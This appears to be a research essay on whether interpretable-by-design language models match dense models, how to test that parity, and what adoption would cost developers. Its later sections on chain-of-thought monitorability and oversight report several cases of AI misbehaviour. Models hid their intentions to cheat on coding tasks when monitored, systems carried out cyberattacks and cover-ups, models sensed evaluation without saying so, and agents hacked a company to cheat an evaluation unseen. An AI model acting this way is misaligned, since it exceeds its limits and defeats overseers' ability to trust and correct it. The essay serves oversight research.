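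Finding no statistically significant difference is much weaker evidence of parity than passing a non-inferiority test. A small drug trial often finds no significant difference even when one drug is clearly worse, because its confidence interval is wide enough to include both zero and a large loss. Treating that result as proof of equality rewards researchers for running small trials, whereas the same wide interval would make the drug fail a non-inferiority test.

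For an interpretable model, a margin in compute is more useful than one in nats. With the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a developer willing to use 25% more compute could accept a gap of 0.051 nats when the dense model's reducible loss is 1.5 nats, but only 0.017 nats when it is 0.5.

Developers could also express the margin as lost time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On this measure, a gap of 0.02 equals about 11 months of progress at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. The conversion would differ for other kinds of text.

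### How many questions a benchmark needs

Suppose a dense model and a constrained model each answer 500 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

```
sqrt(2 * 0.5 * 0.5 / 1000) = 2.24 percentage points
```

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, each way. This test couldn't rule out that the constrained model is 2.5 points worse, the margin that Ley and colleagues used for PRISM.

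Errors are rarely independent, though, because both models tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Paired scoring takes advantage of this by comparing the models question by question:

```
standard error = sqrt((b + c - (b - c)^2) / n)
```

Here b is the share of questions that only the dense model gets right, c is the share that only the constrained model gets right, and n is the number of questions. Questions on which the models agree add no noise. The last two columns of the table give the number of questions needed for two truly equal models to pass the test 80% of the time.

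| Questions only one model gets right | Interval with 1,000 questions | Needed for a 2.5-point margin | Needed for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent errors) | ±4.4 points | 6,300 | 39,000 |
| 20% | ±2.8 points | 2,500 | 16,000 |
| 10% | ±2.0 points | 1,300 | 7,800 |

If the models disagreed on only 10% of the questions, equal scores on 1,000 questions would rule out a 2.5-point loss. Paired scoring requires no extra training, only a record of each model's answers.

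Adding benchmark questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training text, so training the same design again gives a somewhat different score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. At 1 billion parameters, for some collections, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks. With noise that large, comparing one run of each design leaves an uncertainty of about ±5.5 points. Three runs of each would reduce it to about ±3.2.

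Averaging over many benchmarks helps more. With the standard deviation of 0.2 points that Zhao and colleagues measured on a 12-benchmark average, the uncertainty for single runs would be about ±0.6 points. But an average can hide a serious loss on one ability, so a test should set a margin for the average and separate, wider margins for the abilities that matter most.

### A fair twin

The dense comparison model should have the same training text in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same transformer as the constrained model, so that only the interpretability constraint can explain a gap in performance. Both models should also use the same total compute, including everything the constrained design needs, such as labeling 11 billion passages for Steerling or training the dense model that MoE-X started from.

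Equal tuning effort may be the hardest condition to meet. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 combinations it appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

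A poorly tuned baseline can create apparent parity by itself. Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each at its two or three best learning rates. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than the one Nvidia had reported for the same data and training budget. That gap is as large as PRISM's whole margin, and the optimizer studies found similar problems with baselines. Unequal tuning can also favor ordinary transformers, because engineers have spent years tuning them and very little time tuning constrained ones. Researchers should therefore give both designs the same tuning budget and publish it.

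Even a fair comparison may miss a real difference. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where changing only the random seed could move accuracy by 2 to 4 points. At that scale, the test mostly failed to show the benefit of Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three before it. In a later study, which used better text and at least ten times as much of it, Canon layers improved the transformer in every matched comparison, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks.

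Monet's models trained on 100 billion tokens, and PRISM's on 10 to 50 billion, so their near-ties with dense models may partly reflect tests that can't detect a real difference. Designers of drug trials call the ability to detect such a difference assay sensitivity. Researchers could check it by adding a third model with a known handicap, such as a dense model trained on 20% less text. If the test can't distinguish that model from the full dense one, a tie between the constrained model and the full dense one is weak evidence of parity.

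### Several sizes and a forecast made in advance

A test needs models of several sizes because a performance gap can grow with scale, as lightweight convolution's did. Still, ranking models at a single small size is a reasonable guide to which will do better at larger sizes. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked collections of training text using 150-million-parameter models, about 80% of their pairwise choices were right at 1 billion parameters. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same compute. But designs near parity are the hardest to rank this way, because ranking works best when the candidates differ widely and the noise is low.

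Extrapolating further depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which small runs barely constrain. Lourie and colleagues show this by comparing transformers that normalize before each step with ones that normalize after it, a choice that took researchers years to settle. They fitted curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Normalizing before each step scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves eventually crossed and normalizing afterwards won, but the curves did not cross when both designs shared one value. A parity study should report both kinds of fit and treat a conclusion that depends on the choice as unsettled.

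The best check is to publish a forecast of the performance gap, with an uncertainty interval, and then train both the interpretable model and its conventional twin at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues point out that developers usually validate their forecasts on the model they chose to train and never see how the alternative would have done. Steerling's forecast has this limitation because it covered only the interpretable model.

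Such a study would be expensive for a university but not for a frontier developer. By Allen-Zhu's figures, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips and costs roughly $100,000. At the same rate:

- A dense twin for Steerling would cost about $160,000.
- Dense and constrained twins at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each, would cost about $1 million in total, plus tuning.
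- A final pair with 30 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter models would cost about $6 million.

The final pair would use about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOPs per model, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude below Grok 4. Marin's accurate forecast covered the same distance. Some frontier models may be closer to the final pair than Grok 4 is. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs.

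### Equal loss and equal capability

Loss is much less noisy than benchmark scores, so researchers could skip most benchmarks if equal loss guaranteed equal capability. There is good evidence that equal loss usually does mean equal capability when the training text is the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports on more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models). With the same text and tokenizer, an ordinary transformer and Mamba had nearly the same relationship between training loss and test performance. Lourie and colleagues found the same for their two transformer designs on several simple tasks.

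Allen-Zhu found an important exception among linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. At 8 billion parameters, all the linear models had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the ordinary transformer. Allen-Zhu then gave each model in the study five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year. Without the unrelated text, every model was at least 99% accurate. With 2,000 tokens of it, no linear model at any size exceeded 73.3%.

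One linear model averaged 67.9% on 13 standard benchmarks, and a transformer with Canon layers averaged 67.1%. On the birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the linear model scored 68.2% and the transformer 98.2%. These results don't contradict the evidence from *LLMs on the Line*, because standard benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, and linear models are good at that. Even a common retrieval test failed to reveal the weakness, because the sentence hidden in the text is so conspicuous that linear models learn to keep it. Tay and colleagues had also found designs that did much worse on language understanding at equal loss.

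ProtoT seems the most likely of the interpretable designs to have this weakness, because it also compresses earlier text into a fixed number of channels. PRISM and Steerling keep ordinary attention, so they are probably less at risk. The birth-year test takes little enough compute to run on all of them.

Capabilities are also harder to forecast than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Twins trained on the same text avoid most of this second problem, but their task scores can still change unpredictably with scale.

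A partial remedy is to measure the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer, instead of how often it ranks that answer first. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the outcome of more than 80% of pairwise comparisons between models at 1 billion parameters on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the compute. No measure helps if neither model has learned the skill. When Allen-Zhu asked models for a birth year that they could work out only by combining two statements, nearly all did about as well as guessing, so a tie on that question is not evidence of parity.

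### Reinforcement learning, long contexts and agents

Nearly all parity comparisons so far use models trained only to predict text. Frontier developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs such as correct solutions or working code. This stage has become so important that developers disagree about how much a model's loss at predicting text reveals. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that OpenAI and its competitors should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply for Anthropic, argues that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

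Faisal reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models' capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

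These comparisons show that a frontier model gains a large part of its ability after the stage at which researchers have tested for parity. They don't show that an interpretable model would gain less from reinforcement learning, because the models differ in their later training and not in an interpretability constraint.

A constraint may matter more at that later stage because reasoning models write long solutions and have to retrieve details from them, so a small weakness in recall could cause many errors. Allen-Zhu also argues that later training mostly sharpens skills the model already has, which would make a missing skill hard to add.

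Small gaps can also accumulate when a model works as an agent and takes many steps with tools. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 37% of these tasks, while one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time would finish 22%. The difference may be smaller in practice because real agents can correct some of their mistakes. Still, a margin for agents should apply to the share of whole tasks they complete.

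There seem to be no published results for interpretable language models after large-scale reinforcement learning, on long contexts, or as agents. Steerling's instruction tuning is the closest case, but Steerling has no matched dense model to compare it with.

### Testing interpretability as strictly

An interpretable model that is merely non-inferior in performance needs some other advantage, as a non-inferior drug does. Researchers should show that people understand it better than a matched dense model, even with the best post-hoc tools applied to the dense model. They should test performance and interpretability on the same checkpoint, because most designs can trade one for the other. Adding normalization to SoLU, for example, probably traded some interpretability for performance.

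In a practical test, people would predict how the model will behave on new inputs, including where it will make mistakes. OpenAI's bracket circuit passed a small version of this test. In another test, they would correct a fault by changing a readable component, then check that the fault is gone and other abilities are intact. A second group should attempt the same tasks in the same amount of time, using the dense twin and post-hoc tools. If the design has a bypass, its developers should also report how much the loss rises, in nats, when they remove it.

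Researchers should measure interpretability at every model size and after every stage of training, because it can decline. Raters found a smaller share of neurons interpretable in the largest SoLU model than in smaller ones, and Steerling's named and learned concepts became more entangled during instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the model reaches them through its readable parts. Penalties that keep those parts meaningful may have to continue throughout later training, which could reduce performance.

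### Evidence from weakest to strongest

The list ranks the quality of the performance comparison, regardless of how well the design did.

1. Benchmark comparisons with models that had different data and compute. Steerling-8B's published scores are of this kind.
2. Matched comparisons on images or with very small language models. ProtoPNet, concept bottlenecks and B-cos networks have the image results, while CRATE, ProtoT and the dual-stream transformer have language results below 100 million parameters.
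3. A rough overall estimate of the compute multiplier. Weight-sparse transformers have only this, but a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times the compute is too large for a better test to turn into parity.
4. Matched comparisons at one or a few sizes, with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters and little or no repetition. MoE-X, ParityTransformer, PRISM and Monet belong here, as does EMO, which has the longest training runs of the group.
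5. Scaling curves fitted to both designs. Steerling's sweep has these, though Madsen and colleagues don't state the gap in nats and the concept library was too large for the smallest models.
6. Matched pairs over a very wide range of sizes. SoLU with normalization has these up to 50 billion parameters.
7. A forecast of the gap, published in advance and confirmed by larger twins with several seeds and a stated margin. No interpretable design has this. Olmo Hybrid, which wasn't built for interpretability, comes fairly close, because Merrill and colleagues fitted curves to both designs before comparing a large hybrid with a similar transformer.
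8. The same result in finished models, after reinforcement learning, on long contexts and in agent tasks, with equally strict tests of interpretability. No interpretable design has this either.

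## Whether frontier developers would accept the constraint

A developer could agree that an interpretable model performs as well as a dense one and still reject it because of its cost. Some of that cost can be estimated from published figures.

### What the extra compute would cost

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip. At $2 an hour, training Grok 4 would have cost about $490 million.

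The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion.

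The table shows how much three penalties would add. A 2% overhead is close to the slowdown from PRISM's prototypes. A factor of 1.3 corresponds to a gap of 0.02 nats when the dense model's reducible loss is 0.5 nats. A factor of 100 is the low end of the estimate for weight-sparse models.

| Penalty | Added to a run like Grok 4's | Added to OpenAI's 2024 research compute | Added to Anthropic's yearly compute |
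|---|---|---|---|
| 2% more | $10 million | $100 million | $0.8 billion |
| 1.3 times | $150 million | $1.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 100 times | $49 billion | $495 billion | $4 trillion |

The last two columns are upper limits, because some of that compute would never run the constrained design. The first column is probably too low for the newest models, whose costs are mostly unpublished.

For a single run, the two smaller penalties are easily affordable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $178 million a day, which is more than the extra $150 million. A 100-fold penalty is unaffordable, since it would add $49 billion, about what OpenAI committed to spend on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

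### Serving customers and rebuilding software

A constraint may also make a model more expensive to run, depending on how the developer makes up the lost performance. Training a model of the same size on more text adds nothing to the cost of each answer. If the developer instead splits the extra compute evenly between size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a 1.3-fold penalty in training compute raises both the model's size and the cost of each answer by about 14%.

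Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, which left a gross margin of 40%. If serving costs had been 14% higher, the margin would have been about 32%. Weight-sparse models are expensive to run as well as to train. If serving had taken 100 times the compute, it would have cost Anthropic $270 billion, or 60 times its revenue.

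Passing the cost on to customers would be hard. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported savings from AI of less than 10%. Compute is also scarce. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. A readability constraint may therefore use compute that customers would have paid for.

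Developers would also have to rebuild some of their highly tuned code for attention, for splitting a model across thousands of chips and for running it at low numerical precision. PRISM and Steerling would need the least new code because they leave the transformer's layers alone, while ProtoT and weight-sparse models would need much more. Retuning could cost more than programming. If it took a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs, it would cost $450 million, nearly as much as training Grok 4.

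Developers change their architectures when they expect better performance. Moonshot AI rebuilt its Kimi models around linear attention, and mixture-of-experts models became common because they gave more capability for the same compute. An interpretability constraint would take similar effort without the expected performance gain, so developers would need another reason to adopt it.

Falling prices make a small cost penalty easier to absorb. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, about five weeks of progress would offset a 1.3-fold penalty, and about 22 months would offset a 100-fold penalty. But competitors' costs also fall, so the only developer to accept a 1.3-fold penalty would stay about five weeks behind.

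### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done

OpenAI's sparse models are the most ambitious recent attempt at an interpretable architecture, but the company's researchers don't expect to build a frontier model that way. OpenAI describes the sparse models as a complement to post-hoc analysis and says that dense models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy, though more efficient training methods "might be easier to put in production". Its objection is therefore to the inefficiency of this particular constraint, and would apply less to a design with a penalty near 1.3.

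Anthropic's experience with SoLU suggests that developers may not adopt an interpretable design even if it sacrifices little performance or training speed. Models using SoLU with normalization performed as well as ordinary models and trained almost as fast, yet Anthropic does not seem to have announced a Claude model that uses it. Elhage and colleagues had come to doubt their measure of how much SoLU improved interpretability, which may be enough to explain why.

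Anthropic still studies structural changes when they offer a specific kind of control. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, to particular modules of a language model. People can switch these modules off to control what the model knows without understanding the computation inside them, much as with EMO's groups of experts.

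Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they need answers about models that already exist.

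Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly, measuring progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said this change was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. That work applied post-hoc tools to an ordinary model.

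Such tools have improved quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation, the list of numbers inside the model being studied, into a written description. The other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

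The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Simpler tools can also work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to earn its training reward, and describes detecting it in real time with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, just as Guide Labs has in interpretable-by-design architectures.

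The case for accepting a constraint weakens if post-hoc tools become good enough. Lindsey says that Anthropic's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but the team responded by working to improve them. A new architecture would need a series of scaling tests and then a full training run before it helped anyone, so it fits badly into a plan that favors results within 18 months.

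### Readable reasoning as a constraint developers already keep

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers adopted this because it improved performance, but it also constrains the model in a way that lets people read part of its computation. Inside a transformer, information moves only up through the layers. When the model processes a later token, it can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. A calculation with more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the written text.

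In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that reading a model's chain of thought gives people an unusual chance to catch it planning to misbehave, but that developers could easily lose that chance. More reinforcement learning might make the chain of thought drift away from ordinary language, and new architectures might not need to reason in text at all. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy a model.

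Training directly on a model's chain of thought is another danger. Earlier in 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought for plans to cheat on coding tasks. When they also penalized these plans too heavily during training, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some gains in behavior or ability that they could get by training the reasoning directly.

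Under this constraint, information can still bypass the readable part, a weakness PRISM and Steerling share. The model never has to write out a calculation short enough to fit within its layers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The architecture still has its text bottleneck, but as models improve, they seem to do more of their thinking without passing through it.

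Developers also face pressure to remove the bottleneck of written reasoning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits. In 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described Coconut, a method that feeds the final hidden state back into the model in place of a written token. With GPT-2, Coconut solved 97.0% of a set of logic puzzles that require search, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school math it did worse, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

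Those results are from a very small model, so they are as hard to extrapolate as the ones for interpretable designs. Hidden-state reasoning is also awkward to train, because each step has to wait for the previous one, whereas a transformer can process existing text in parallel. For now, these difficulties give developers a reason to keep reasoning in readable text. If hidden-state reasoning clearly performed better at large scale, developers would have to give up performance to keep the text, which would be the real test of whether they accept the constraint.

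Current commitments are weaker than that situation would require. Roughly as the position paper asked, Anthropic and OpenAI publish evidence that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, but publishing it doesn't oblige them to reverse the trend. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. OpenAI calls full reliance on the chain of thought a "brittle" strategy.

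### Customers in regulated fields

Some customers might pay for interpretability. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) lists hiring, medicine, legal work and drug discovery as fields that need reliable and accountable models. Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, also reports that suppressing concepts in Steerling cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labeled examples achieved. A company that has to correct a model's behavior and document the correction might well value this kind of control.

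US lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but they can often do this with a small model trained on structured data, where Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest. Demand from regulated fields may therefore support specialized interpretable models without changing what frontier developers build. It would change what they build only if these customers wanted frontier abilities and rejected post-hoc explanations.

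### Coordination among developers

If every competitor accepts a penalty that would put one company five weeks behind, none of them loses its relative position. Coordination could therefore make a 1.3-fold penalty acceptable, and an agreement to slow development would make the lost weeks less of an objection. Coordination would do little to make a 100-fold penalty acceptable, because absorbing it would still take more money and chips than any one developer has.

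Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if developers coordinate on pace. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. Evaluators with such access could check that a company was using an agreed constraint. They would still need a way to tell whether the constraint made the model more readable, and none of the three proposed measurements is designed to show this.

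### Making parity a legal question

The law could take this choice away from developers. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, reports a proposal by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril that legislators require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril sees the main obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that they could apply in their head. This objection hardly applies to a frontier language model, though it fits a three-rule model for predicting reoffending well.

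To apply the rule to language models, a regulator would have to decide what counts as performing as well. On Nemotron, PRISM would pass under the accuracy margin that Ley and colleagues used, but a developer would call it a failure because it needed about 4.3 times the compute to match its baseline's perplexity.

Who bears the burden of proof would matter just as much. If regulators had to prove that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes, developers could avoid the duty by never paying for a matched comparison. Requiring developers to prove that their black box was better would give them a strong reason to pay for that comparison, and a small, noisy test would no longer help them.

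The EU's AI Act doesn't require interpretable architectures. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, have not yet taken effect. The closest it comes to regulating architecture is Article 13, which will require developers to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output. The article doesn't prescribe a method, and developers will probably try to comply with documentation and post-hoc tools. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but doesn't specify how the model must work.

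The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOPs to train, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute, its developer generally also has to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer could choose a readable architecture as one way to do this, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Better oversight or false assurance

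The argument for accepting a modest penalty is that failures of oversight already do serious damage. Goodfire describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. If a readable component would reliably expose such a plan, $150 million on a training run is a small price. Post-hoc tools also have a weakness that more money may not fix. Adebayo cites experiments in which sparse autoencoders with random features scored as well as trained ones on standard interpretability tests, so a convincing explanation can have little to do with what the model learned.

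Tapli and colleagues' test with meaningless concepts showed that readable designs can fail in the same way. A constraint doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate, and people may check a built-in explanation less carefully than one they know is an approximation.

Adebayo's marketing describes Steerling as "fully transparent by design", but Madsen and colleagues make no such claim for the whole model. A hospital or regulator that relied on the marketing could approve a use that Madsen and colleagues' claims don't support. A dense model at least has no built-in list of concepts that people could mistake for a complete explanation.

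Which side is right may depend on how developers use the readable part of the model. If they only monitor it, it can expose problems they would otherwise miss. If they also train the model until that part looks harmless, the result Baker and colleagues found could recur, with the bad reasoning moving into the parts the constraint doesn't make readable. Designs with a wide bypass leave the most room for this, and developers are also most likely to accept their performance penalty.
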